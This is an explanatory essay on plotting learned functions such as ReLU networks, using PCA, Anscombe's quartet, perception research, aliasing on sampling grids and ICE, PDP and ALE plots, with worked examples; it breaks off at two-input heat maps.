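# Plotting a learned function so that people can understand it

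## What is a learned function, and what can be plotted of it?

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers, always giving the same output for the same input. A list of stored numbers determines what the function does. A small model may have a few hundred of them and a large language model has billions, and nobody can tell by reading them how the output responds to the input. Plotting is one way to find out. Statisticians plot a model's prediction against one of its inputs, such as a patient's age or a loan applicant's income. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks plot the intermediate values a network computes, and others plot the training error as the stored numbers change.

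### Functions and graphs

A function assigns exactly one output to every input it accepts. The rule for converting degrees Celsius to degrees Fahrenheit, $f(c) = 1.8c + 32$, is a function of one input. Its graph is the infinite set of all pairs of an input and its output, such as (0, 32), (10, 50) and (100, 212). A drawing of the graph uses two perpendicular number lines, called axes, with the horizontal one for the input and the vertical one for the output. Each pair gives the position of one point, and for this function the points form a straight line.

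A function of two inputs gives triples instead of pairs, and these form a surface over a plane. A function of three inputs needs four axes, one more than physical space has. The dimension of a space is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it, so the graph of a function with $n$ inputs and one output lies in $n + 1$ dimensions.

People drew functions before Leibniz introduced the word in 1673. Friendly (2006), in *A Brief History of Data Visualization*, describes an anonymous tenth-century chart of planetary movements with time along one axis. He credits Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century bishop of Lisieux, with the idea of plotting a theoretical function and with seeing how a table of values relates to a plot. Oresme drew a vertical line at each point along a base, with its height showing the intensity of the quantity there. Descartes's *La Géométrie* of 1637 brought a new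 understanding of how the construction of a curve relates to its algebraic equation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Mathematics* (2011). Descartes used slanted coordinates taken from the figure in each problem rather than modern axes, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Descartes’ Mathematics*. In 1669 Christiaan Huygens graphed a distribution of lifespans from a table of London deaths, and in 1786 William Playfair published the first line graphs and bar charts of economic data. Playfair spent several pages explaining how to read a line graph. As late as 1833, the astronomer John Herschel spent three pages on how to plot points on a grid, in the paper that Friendly counts as the first with a modern scatterplot.

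### From a formula to a learned function

Somebody wrote the Fahrenheit formula by hand, and each number in it has a meaning that a person can state (32 is the freezing point of water). For a learned function, a designer chooses a form with blanks in it, called parameters, and an automatic procedure fills them so that the outputs match a set of examples. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) describes learning as a search in which one adjusts a program's many parameters until the program performs well enough.

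A neural network small enough to write out in full shows what this involves. Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024), in *Shallow Neural Network*, a lecture that draws on Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, use one with a single input $x$, a single output $y$ and ten parameters:

$$y = \phi_0 + \phi_1\, a[\theta_{10} + \theta_{11}x] + \phi_2\, a[\theta_{20} + \theta_{21}x] + \phi_3\, a[\theta_{30} + \theta_{31}x]$$

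The letter $a$ stands for a fixed rule, here the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. Each of the three terms $a[\dots]$ is a hidden unit. A parameter that multiplies something is a weight, and a parameter that the network adds is a bias. A hidden unit's activation is its value for one input.

Suppose training has given the three hidden units a weight of 1 each and biases of 0, −2 and −3, and has given the output unit weights of 1, −3 and 2 and a bias of 1. For $x = 2.5$ the hidden units take the values 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The third is 0 because its sum is negative and ReLU clips it. The output is $1 + 2.5 - 1.5 + 0 = 2$. Repeating this for many values of $x$ gives a graph that is flat at 1 up to $x = 0$, climbs to 3 at $x = 2$, falls back to 1 at $x = 3$ and stays there. The plot shows that the learned function is a single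 lopsided bump, which is hard to see from the ten numbers alone.

The bends come from the hidden units. Each unit switches on where its sum crosses zero, and the graph can change direction there. Between two bends, each unit that is on contributes the weight inside it times its output weight, and the slope is the sum of these products. Between 2 and 3, the slope is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-3) = -2$. With $D$ hidden units, the graph has at most $D$ bends and $D + 1$ straight pieces.

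Training sets the ten parameters by reducing a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the examples and is commonly the sum of squared errors. If an example pairs $x = 2.5$ with an output of 2.4, the network above is off by 0.4, and that example adds 0.16 to the loss. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. For the output bias, the rate from this example is $2 \times (2 - 2.4) = -0.8$. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of its rate from each parameter. If that multiple, called the step size, is 0.1, the output bias goes from 1 to 1.08, and the other nine parameters change by the same rule. Training repeats these updates many times over all the examples.

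A designer's choice to build a network from ReLU determines very little about the shape of the function it learns. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proved that such networks can represent every continuous function made of flat pieces, and no others. With enough pieces, these functions can approximate any continuous curve over a bounded range as closely as we like. So someone who knows only that a model is a ReLU network knows that its graph has no jumps and no truly curved stretches, and must look at the trained function to learn more about its shape.

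A language model has the same ingredients in far larger numbers, but its input is text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information between positions in the text, and then a block of hidden units transforms the list at each position separately. These units are much like those above, but usually have a smoother bend than ReLU's. At the end, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The designer still chooses the form beforehand. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists five quantities that, together with the details of the architecture, fix the number of parameters: the size of the vocabulary, the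 length of each token's list, the longest text the model accepts, the number of layers and the width of the hidden layers. OpenAI made four versions of its 2019 model GPT-2, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, by varying the list length and the number of layers.

### Inputs, activations and parameters

A plot of a network can take its axes from the input space, the activation space or the parameter space. In the small network, the input space is a line, since $x$ is one number. The activation space has three dimensions, one for each hidden unit, and the input $x = 2.5$ gives the point (2.5, 0.5, 0). As $x$ changes, this point traces a bent path. The parameter space has ten dimensions, and a trained network is a single point in it.

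Activations change with every input, while parameters stay fixed after training. The appendix to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) has separate tables for a network's weights and its states. Different points in parameter space can represent the same function. Swapping the small network's first and second hidden units changes the list of ten numbers but not the graph. Doubling a unit's input weight and bias while halving its output weight also leaves the graph unchanged.

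In realistic models, the three spaces differ greatly in size. In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a property of that case. A network with 12 input columns and one layer of 50 hidden units has 701 parameters: 600 weights and 50 biases going into the hidden units, then 50 weights and one bias for the output. Many tabular models are instead collections of decision trees, which have no hidden units and so no activation space in this sense. A collection of 500 trees, each with eight end points, has 3,500 thresholds and 4,000 output values.

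Language models with seven or eight billion parameters are a fair standard of comparison. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of openly available models, counts 152.4 million downloads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more than for any other model in its lists between 7 and 100 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers, represents each token with 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, according to the comparison of open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). A later 7B model in the same series also has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025).

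| Space | What one point is | Tabular network | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | one case, or one text | 12 | 4,096 per token; about 4.1 million for a text of 1,000 tokens |
| Activations | the network's internal state for one input | 50 | 4,096 per token after each layer; 131,072 over all 32 layers |
| Parameters | one complete trained model | 701 | 7.30 billion |

The activation figure for OLMo-2-7B is an undercount because it leaves out the hidden units inside the layers. Each layer has 11,008 of them, which makes 352,256 per token across all 32 layers. The parameter count follows from the same dimensions. Each layer has four 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices and three 4,096 by 11,008 matrices for its hidden units. The 32 layers hold 6.48 billion parameters, and two 100,352 by 4,096 matrices, which translate tokens into lists and lists back into tokens, bring the total to 7.30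 billion.

Language models are also harder to plot because their inputs are tokens, which are separate items with no natural order. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so tokens can't serve directly as a horizontal axis the way numbers such as age or income can. The axis has to come from a measurable property of the text, such as the length of a line or the size of a number mentioned in it, or from the model's activations or parameters.

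### Getting down to two axes

Paper and screens have two dimensions, so every plot of a space with more dimensions leaves something out. Three ways of choosing what to leave out are common, and a toy example shows the difference between two of them. Suppose a model predicts a flat's monthly rent from its floor area $A$ in square metres and its storey $s$, and has learned the function $10A + As$.

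A slice follows the function along one or two directions while holding everything else fixed, so it depends on the values at which the rest is fixed. With the storey fixed at 0, the rent rises by 10 for each extra square metre. With the storey fixed at 5, it rises by 15. Both slices are exact, and they differ because the effect of area depends on the storey, which statisticians call an interaction. An average curve plots the function against one input after averaging over the others, so it depends on which cases are included in the average. If the data consist of one flat on the ground floor and one on the fifth, the average curve rises by 12.5 per square metre, a rate that holds for neither flat.

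Slicing and averaging also work outside the input space. A slice through parameter space shows how the training loss changes as the parameters move away from their trained values in a chosen direction. Averaging a hidden unit's activation over many texts that share some property gives one point on a curve for that unit.

A projection starts from a set of points, for instance the activations that a thousand texts produce at one layer, and gives each point a position in two or three dimensions. The simplest projection keeps two coordinates and drops the rest. People then look for clusters, lines or loops among the plotted dots. A projection of activations has no axis for the model's output, but the colour of the dots can show the output or some property of the text.

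Principal component analysis (PCA) is a projection whose directions are calculated from the data. It first subtracts the average from every point to centre the points on zero. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, followed by the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. A plot usually shows the first two directions. For example, the four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) have an average of zero, and their squared distances from the centre add up to 20. Along the diagonal through (1, 1), their coordinates are 2.12, 2.12, −2.12 and −2.12, whose squares add up to 18. Along the perpendicular diagonal, each coordinate is 0.71 or −0.71, and the squares add up to 2. The first direction therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the variation, but a plot of that direction alone puts (2, 1) and (1, 2) on the same spot. With enough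 texts, PCA on one layer of OLMo-2-7B gives 4,096 perpendicular directions, of which a flat plot shows two. Authors often print each direction's percentage beside its axis. When both percentages are small, dots that are close together in the plot may be far apart in the other 4,094 directions. PCA can also introduce errors of its own.

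## What does a graph show that a formula or a list of outputs hides?

Suppose a network with one input and three hidden units has learned this function, where $r$ is ReLU:

$$f(x) = r(x) - 2\,r(x-1) + r(x-2)$$

It is hard to tell from the formula what this function does. At $x = 100$ the three terms are 100, −198 and 98, and few people would notice that the terms cancel for every input above 2. We can work out the shape by taking the units in the order in which they switch on. Below 0 every unit is off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, so the output is $x$. Between 1 and 2 the second unit is also on, and the output is $x - 2(x-1) = 2 - x$. Above 2 all three are on, and the output is $x - 2(x-1) + (x-2) = 0$. The graph shows all this without any algebra, as a triangular bump that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, returns to 0 at $x = 2$ and stays at 0 everywhere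 else.

### One graph, many sets of parameters

All four sets of parameters below produce exactly this bump. Each cell gives a hidden unit's weight, bias and output weight. The output bias is always 0.

| Version | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, −2 | 1, −2, 1 |
| Reordered | 1, −2, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, −2 |
| Second unit rescaled | 1, 0, 1 | 2, −2, −1 | 1, −2, 1 |
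| Mirrored | −1, 2, 1 | −1, 1, −2 | −1, 0, 1 |

Reordering and rescaling also left the earlier network's graph unchanged. Three units have six possible orders, and a layer of 50 units has about $3 \times 10^{64}$. Rescaling works because ReLU's output doubles when its input doubles, so $-2\,r(x-1)$ and $-r(2x-2)$ are equal for every $x$. The same is true for any positive factor, so infinitely many sets of parameters give the same function. The mirrored version, whose units are on at the left and switch off as $x$ increases, works only because this particular bump is symmetric.

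The graph shows the function, and each row of the table is only one encoding of it. Someone comparing the rows number by number could easily conclude that they describe four different models. The −2 in the first row doesn't show that the second unit matters most, because the rescaling gives all three output weights size 1 without changing the function. But the graph doesn't show individual units, so finding out how the network computes the bump still requires its parameters or activations.

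### Same numbers, different shapes

People often summarize a long list of values with a few numbers, such as a mean or a correlation. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four data sets of 11 pairs each to show what such summaries can hide. In all four, the mean of $x$ is 9, the mean of $y$ is 7.5 and the best-fitting straight line is $y = 3 + 0.5x$. GraphPad, a statistics software company, lists other statistics that match, including the standard error of the slope and the P value for the hypothesis that the true line is flat.

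The four scatterplots look very different. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (Matejka and Fitzmaurice, 2017) describes the first as a somewhat noisy line and the second as a parabola. The third is a straight line with one point far from it. In the fourth, ten points form a vertical line and a single outlier gives the fitted line its slope. So the fitted line describes only the first set reasonably well.

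Anscombe was arguing against a belief, common at the time, that calculations are exact, graphs are rough, and looking at the data is a kind of cheating. He advised analysts to "make both calculations and graphs", a line that opens Autodesk Research's *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2017), a web page about Matejka and Fitzmaurice's work. Other calculations do tell his four sets apart. According to GraphPad, the sets differ on a runs test, which checks whether a straight line suits the data, and on tests of whether the errors follow a normal distribution. But an analyst has to suspect a problem before choosing a test for it, whereas anyone who plots the second set can see its curve.

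Matejka and Fitzmaurice wrote a program that makes such sets in a chosen shape. One set they started from was Alberto Cairo's Datasaurus, whose scatterplot is a drawing of a dinosaur. OpenIntro's *Data Set* points out that a shapeless cloud could have the same summary statistics as its 142 points. The program repeatedly moves one or more points a tiny distance at random and checks that the means, standard deviations and correlation still match the original to two decimal places. It favours moves that bring the points closer to a target shape, such as a star. Early on it also accepts some moves that don't, because otherwise it could get stuck. In one example, 200,000 rounds took about ten minutes on a laptop. The program turned the Datasaurus into twelve other scatterplots, all with a mean $x$ of 54.26, a mean $y$ of 47.83 and a correlation of −0.06.

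These sets prove that very different shapes can share the same statistics. Their makers built them for this purpose, so we can't infer from them how often this happens in real data. Some plots can also hide differences in shape. Matejka and Fitzmaurice made six distributions with identical boxplots, which is possible because a boxplot draws only five summary numbers: the median, the two quartiles and the ends of the two whiskers.

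The training loss of a learned function is a summary number too. Suppose one model's output is 0.1 too high on each of 100 cases, while another is exact on 99 and off by 1 on the last. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01. If we plot their outputs beside the correct values, the first model's curve is slightly too high everywhere, while the second model's curve matches except for a single spike.

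### Why shapes are easier to find in a picture

A plot of a function is easier to use than a complete table of the same values, even though both contain the same information. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be worked out from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. Tables and plots of the same values are usually informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

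Larkin and Simon wrote programs that solve problems from a list of sentences, and compared this with solving the same problems from a diagram. In one problem, two weights hang from ropes and three pulleys, and the task is to find the ratio of the weights. The solution takes seven steps either way. With the list, the program examines entries 138 times to find the facts it needs, because facts about the same rope may be far apart. In the diagram, those facts are in the same place or next to each other, so finding them takes almost no searching.

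Their second problem, a geometry proof, is more about recognition. The written version started with 15 elements. Before applying any theorem, the program had to add 78 more, such as segments and angles that the text implies but doesn't mention. The theorems then added only 10. Larkin and Simon assume that a person looking at the drawing gets the 78 elements with essentially no effort. Much of the claimed advantage depends on that assumption, and the counts come from programs, not from timing people. In a later review, *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers still complained that nobody clearly understood the mental processes that make pictures helpful.

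Still, the account fits the bump well. A table of its values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 has 201 rows. Finding the largest value takes 200 comparisons, and checking that the bump is symmetric means comparing 100 pairs of rows from opposite halves. In a plot, the peak is the highest point and the symmetry is easy to see. Larkin and Simon give the example of points on a graph, where people readily recognise smooth curves, maxima and jumps that they would miss in a table of coordinates. They add that some of this recognition has to be learned. For example, a chess player sees an open file (a column of empty squares) where a beginner sees only separate squares.

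How well people read a plot also depends on how it represents the numbers. In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) ranked ten visual judgements by how accurately they expected people to make them. Position along a common scale is first, and position along separate but identical scales is second. Length, direction and angle tie for third. Area is next, followed by volume and curvature, which tie, and then shading and colour saturation, which tie for last.

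Cleveland and McGill tested part of this ranking in two experiments, each with usable answers from 51 people. In the first, people looked at two marked bars, or two segments of stacked bars, and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. When both started from the same baseline, people could compare the positions of their ends. When they started at different heights, people had to compare lengths, and their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. The second experiment compared bar charts with pie charts. Converted back from their logarithmic scale, a typical error was about 4 percentage points for pies and 2 for bars. People with technical training did no better than people without it.

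These two experiments didn't cover the lower ranks, which Cleveland and McGill based on earlier research and their own reasoning. Their later paper, *An experiment in graphical perception*, found that people judge length more accurately than angle and slope, and area least accurately. All of these are small tasks with a correct numerical answer, so they are much simpler than interpreting a plot of a model.

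An ordinary line plot does well on this ranking because it gives each value a position, but Cleveland and McGill think its real strength is that it lets people see how $y$ changes with $x$. They redrew one curve as pairs of bars, with one bar for each $x$ and one for each $y$. All the values are still readable, but the curve is very hard to make out because the slopes from point to point are gone. They suggest that people judge the directions between pairs of points and imagine a smooth curve through them. This is a conjecture, but the redrawn plot is good evidence that the slopes matter.

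Comparing two curves is harder than reading one. Cleveland and McGill found that when people try to judge the vertical distance between two curves, they tend to judge the shortest distance instead. The curves $y = x^2$ and $y = x^2 + 1$ are exactly 1 apart vertically at every $x$. But with equal units on both axes, the point on the lower curve at $x = 3$ is only about 0.17 from the upper curve, so the curves seem to converge. To see where two models disagree, it is better to plot the difference between their outputs.

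### How a plot with one input can mislead

Plotting software evaluates a function at a finite set of inputs, called a grid, and usually joins the results with straight lines. The plot is reliable at the grid points, but the lines between them are guesses.

For instance, the function $\sin(20\pi x)$ completes ten waves as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. On a grid with steps of 0.1, the inputs are $k/10$ for whole numbers $k$, and the outputs are $\sin(2\pi k)$, which is always 0, so the plot is a flat line. Halving the step is a natural check, but it doesn't reveal the error here, because with steps of 0.05 the outputs are $\sin(\pi k)$, which is also always 0. Halving the step again, to 0.025, gives 0, 1, 0, −1 and so on, and the ten waves appear as a zigzag.

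A step of 0.09 misleads in another way. The outputs are $\sin(1.8\pi k)$, which equals $-\sin(0.2\pi k)$, so the plot shows a slow wave that repeats every 0.9. Engineers call this aliasing. In general, on an evenly spaced grid, a wave that repeats in less than two steps gives the same outputs as some slower wave or a flat line. Adding a few random inputs would expose the problem here, because nearly every input outside the original grid gives a nonzero output.

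Random inputs help less with a narrow spike. Replacing $x$ with $1000x - 504$ in the bump function squeezes the bump into the interval from 0.504 to 0.506 without changing its height. A grid with steps of 0.01 has points at 0.50 and 0.51, so it misses the bump. A hundred random inputs between 0 and 1 would also miss it about four times out of five. Three hidden units are enough to make such a spike, so a finite list of outputs can't rule one out unless we know something else about the function.

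A limit on how steep the function can get also limits what a plot can miss between grid points. If the slope never exceeds $L$ in size and the function is zero at two neighbouring grid points a distance $h$ apart, it can't go further from zero than $Lh/2$ between them. The spike has a slope of 1,000. On a grid with steps of 0.01 the limit is therefore 5, so a spike of height 1 can fit between two grid points without showing in the plot. With steps of 0.0001 the limit is 0.05, so at least one grid point will show the spike.

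For a small ReLU network, the parameters give a better answer, because they determine exactly where each hidden unit switches on or off. For the spike, this happens at inputs 0.504, 0.505 and 0.506. The function is straight between them, so a plot that includes those inputs and the ends of the range is exact. Models made of decision trees have flat stretches and sudden jumps. Joining grid points with straight lines turns each jump into a ramp that isn't in the model, but the stored thresholds give the correct positions of the jumps.

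The choice of axes can mislead even when the grid is fine enough. Suppose the bump network's second output weight is −1.9 instead of −2. On a plot from 0 to 2, the two graphs never differ by more than 0.1. Beyond 2, however, the altered function rises by 0.1 for each unit of $x$ and reaches 10.1 at $x = 102$, where the original is still 0.

The vertical range also matters. Software usually fits it to the data, so an output that varies only between 0.500 and 0.501 has hills as tall as one that varies between 0 and 1. On an axis that runs to 100, the bump would be barely visible. Stretching an axis also changes the angles that people use to judge a trend. With equal units, the sides of the bump are at 45 degrees, but if one unit is ten times as long on the horizontal axis as on the vertical one, the angle is less than 6 degrees. A logarithmic vertical axis puts equal ratios at equal distances,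 which turns $2^x$ into a straight line. It also removes the flat parts of the bump, since zero has no logarithm.

### When a picture is a good reason to believe something

Philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether a diagram can ever be part of a proof. Giaquinto (2015), in *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics*, argues that it can, for example where someone has proved that the rules for manipulating the diagrams are sound. The main danger, in his view, is generalising from a figure that is too specific. Any drawing of a triangle has either three acute angles or two, and a reader can easily rely on such a feature without noticing, even when the argument is meant to cover all triangles. Even Cauchy made this kind of mistake. His 1813 argument about the angles of polygons overlooked that changing one angle of a trapezoid can make it concave. Similarly, someone who has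 only seen the symmetric bump might suppose that three-unit networks always produce symmetric ones.

A drawn curve can also fail to match its function. Giaquinto gives the example of $x \sin(1/x)$, which oscillates endlessly as $x$ approaches zero, so nobody can draw its curve there. He also gives the example of $x^2 - 2$, whose graph crosses the horizontal axis at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414. If we allow only fractions as inputs, the function is never zero, because $\sqrt{2}$ isn't a fraction, yet its graph looks the same. Reading a zero off the graph therefore depends on knowing which inputs the function accepts.

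A ReLU network with finitely many units can't oscillate endlessly, because its graph has finitely many straight pieces. If a plot includes every bend, we have good reason to trust its overall shape within the range it covers, which we didn't have for the flat line for $\sin(20\pi x)$.

Very fine detail can still be uncertain. The curve $y = 1/x$ and the line $y = 2 - x$ seem to touch at $x = 1$ without crossing. If the curve dipped a tiny distance below the line near that point, the drawing would look the same. Giaquinto uses a general version of this example to argue that a picture can suggest how to prove something that it can't establish by itself. Subtracting the line from the curve gives

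$$\frac{1}{x} - (2 - x) = \frac{(x-1)^2}{x}$$

For positive $x$, this is never negative and is zero only at $x = 1$, so the curve and the line do touch there without crossing.

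## How can a function of many inputs be drawn on two axes?

The full graph of a model with 11 inputs needs 12 axes. To draw part of it on two, we can put one input on the horizontal axis and the model's output on the vertical axis, but we must choose values for the other 10 inputs. The most widely used plots take these values from the rows of a data set. They differ in which rows they use at each point along the horizontal axis, and in whether they average the model's outputs or the changes in its outputs.

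### One line for each row

Suppose a model predicts hourly bike rentals and we want to plot the effect of temperature. We first choose a grid of $K$ temperatures. For every row of the data, software replaces the recorded temperature with each grid value in turn, leaves the rest of the row alone and runs the model. Joining a row's $K$ outputs gives one line for that row. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named the collection of lines an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The average of the lines at each grid value is the partial dependence plot (PDP), which Jerome Friedman had introduced in 2001. If $v$ is a grid value, $r_i$ stands for the other inputs in row $i$ and there are $N$ rows, then

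$$\text{ICE}_i(v) = f(v, r_i) \qquad\qquad \text{PDP}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v, r_i)$$

In the earlier example of rents, the two slices were ICE lines and the average curve was the PDP.

*Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network* (Plate, Bert and colleagues, 2000) presented a similar method a year before Friedman's paper and used it to plot how a network's estimate of lung-cancer risk depends on smoking and drinking. The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works for any predictive model. Goldstein and colleagues consider it the closest forerunner of ICE, but add that it was used only on neural networks and had no readily available software.

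The first choice is the grid. Friedman proposed using the values that occur in the data. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) uses quantiles, which split the rows into groups of equal size, so the grid is fine where there are many rows and coarse where there are few. An evenly spaced grid gives a range with three rows as many points as an equally wide range with three hundred. The number of lines matters too, because thousands of overlapping ICE lines can't be told apart. An example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, uses 20 grid values and draws 50 randomly chosen lines. It also advises checking a model's accuracy on new data first, since explaining the predictions of a poor model is of little use.

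ICE lines often start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. We can centre them by subtracting each line's value at a reference point, so that all lines pass through zero there. Goldstein and colleagues found the plots easiest to read when the reference point was the lowest or highest observed value of the input. They also plot the slope of each line, since people find slopes hard to judge by eye.

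### When the average is flat and the lines are not

Suppose a model has learned the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. Let $x_1$ be uniform on $[-1, 1]$, which means that all values in that range are equally likely, and let $x_2$ be 1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever the value of $x_1$. For a row with $x_2 = 1$, the ICE line for $x_1$ is $v$, which rises from −1 to 1. For a row with $x_2 = -1$, it is $-v$, which falls from 1 to −1. Half the rows have each line, so

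$$\text{PDP}(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}(-v) = 0$$

The PDP is flat, although $x_1$ affects the output in every row. In a sample with 520 ones and 480 minus ones, the PDP would have a slope of 0.04, which is easy to dismiss as noise. More generally, the PDP of a product $h(x_1)\,q(x_2)$ is $h(v)$ multiplied by the average of $q$, so the PDP has the correct shape unless that average is zero, as it is here.

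Goldstein and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on 1,000 rows of simulated data from almost the same example. In their data, the output changes with one input at a slope of 5 when a third input is positive and −5 when it is negative. The PDP was nearly flat, while the ICE lines rose or fell in roughly straight lines.

Real data can look similar. Goldstein and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict house prices in Boston, and plotted its predictions against the age of the homes in a district. The PDP was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline, but the centred ICE lines spread apart by up to about 14 per cent of the range of prices. Colouring the lines by the number of rooms showed that predicted prices mostly rose with age in districts with larger homes and fell in the others.

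This kind of difference between lines is a sign of an interaction. If the effect of $x_1$ doesn't depend on the other inputs, the function has the form $g(x_1) + h(\text{the rest})$. All the ICE lines then have the shape of $g$ and differ only in height, so centring puts them exactly on top of each other. The PDP also has the shape of $g$, so it shows the full effect of $x_1$. But a PDP alone can't show whether the function has this form, because parallel lines and crossing lines can have the same average.

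In scikit-learn's example, which predicts bike rentals with boosted trees, the ICE lines aren't all parallel. Some are flat above 35 °C and others fall. When scikit-learn's developers retrained the model without allowing interactions, the share of the variation in new data that it could predict fell from 62 to 38 per cent. So the interactions made the model's predictions more accurate, but a PDP for a single input averages them away.

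### When inputs move together

Now let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$, with both uniform on $[-1, 1]$. If $t$ is their common value, the model's output on every row is $t^2$, and these outputs average 1/3. The mean of $x_2$ is again zero, so the PDP for $x_1$, which is $v$ times that mean, is flat at 0, even though the outputs for actual rows form a parabola between 0 and 1.

The ICE lines form a fan, since the row with $x_2 = 0.5$ has the line $0.5v$ and the row with $x_2 = -0.8$ has the line $-0.8v$. Goldstein and colleagues mark each line with a dot at the row's real value. Here the dots lie at $(t, t^2)$ and trace the parabola. The rest of each line shows the model's output for rows where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and the data contains no such rows.

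We could instead plot the average output of the rows whose $x_1$ is close to $v$. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, call this a marginal plot. In this example the average is $v^2$, which correctly describes the outputs for real rows but mixes the effects of the two inputs. The plot against $x_2$ is also a parabola, and adding the two gives $2t^2$, twice the actual output. Worse, if the model ignored $x_1$ and computed $x_2^2$, the plot against $x_1$ would still be a parabola.

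Apley and Zhu's own proposal, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. It takes five steps:

1. Cut the range of the input into $K$ bins with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. Apley and Zhu use quantiles, so that each bin has about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in a bin, run the model twice, with the input at the bin's upper edge and at its lower edge, and subtract the second output from the first.
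3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

If $n_k$ is the number of rows in bin $k$, and $k(v)$ is the bin that contains $v$, the curve before the last step is

$$g(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in bin } k} \big[\, f(z_k, r_i) - f(z_{k-1}, r_i) \,\big]$$

With four bins of width 0.5, the example takes only a few lines of arithmetic. For $f = x_1 x_2$, a row's difference is 0.5 times its $x_2$. Because $x_2$ equals $x_1$, its averages in the four bins are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The average differences are therefore −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. Adding them up from left to right gives −0.375, −0.5, −0.375 and 0 at the upper edges of the bins. These values lie exactly on the curve $(v^2 - 1)/2$, which is what we get by integrating the slope, since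 the slope of $f$ in the $x_1$ direction is $x_2$ and rows with $x_1 = z$ have $x_2 = z$:

$$g(v) = \int_{-1}^{v} z \, dz = \frac{v^2 - 1}{2}$$

The mean of this curve over the data is −1/3. Subtracting it gives the centred ALE curve, $v^2/2 - 1/6$. The curve for $x_2$ is the same by symmetry, and the two curves plus the mean output recover the function on every row:

$$\left(\frac{t^2}{2} - \frac{1}{6}\right) + \left(\frac{t^2}{2} - \frac{1}{6}\right) + \frac{1}{3} = t^2$$

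So ALE divides the parabola equally between the two inputs, without counting any of it twice. The two ALE curves add up to the model's output only on the data. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, they add up to 1, while the model's output is −1.

| Plot for $x_1$ | Question it answers | $x_2 = \pm 1$, independent of $x_1$ | $x_2 = x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | What would the model predict for this row if only $x_1$ changed? | $v$ or $-v$ | $v$ times the row's $x_2$ |
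| PDP | What would it predict on average if every row had $x_1 = v$? | 0 | 0 |
| Average output | What does it predict on average for rows that have $x_1$ near $v$? | 0 | $v^2$ |
| ALE | How does a small change in $x_1$ affect the rows near each value, added up from the left? | 0 | $v^2/2 - 1/6$ |

The third column shows that ALE doesn't help with cancellation. Half the differences in each bin are positive and half are negative, so their average is zero, and only the ICE lines show that $x_1$ matters.

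An ALE curve is also easy to misread. Apley and Zhu warn against reading it as the path of one row whose $x_1$ moves over the whole range while the other inputs stay fixed, because each short piece of the curve describes different rows. In our example, the ALE curve is a parabola, but the path for a row with $x_2 = 0.5$ is a straight line with a slope of 0.5.

Apley and Zhu work out a version of this example in which both inputs follow a bell curve and have correlation $\rho$. The PDP is again 0, and the ALE curve is $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)/2$. They write that one could call their ALE curve more revealing, but that the debate is "largely academic" because nobody should interpret the curve for one input alone when the interaction is this strong.

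An ALE plot takes much less computation than a PDP. It runs the model twice per row, however many bins there are, while a PDP runs it once per row for every grid value. Apley and Zhu's bike-rental data has 17,393 rows, so a PDP with 100 grid values takes about 1.7 million runs and an ALE plot takes about 35,000. On their laptop, a PDP took about five seconds and an ALE plot took less than one.

### Heat maps for two inputs

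To see an interaction directly, we can put two inputs on the axes and show the output by colour. The calculation for a two-input PDP is the same as before, except that software replaces two columns at once:

$$\text{PDP}(u, v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(u, v, r_i)$$

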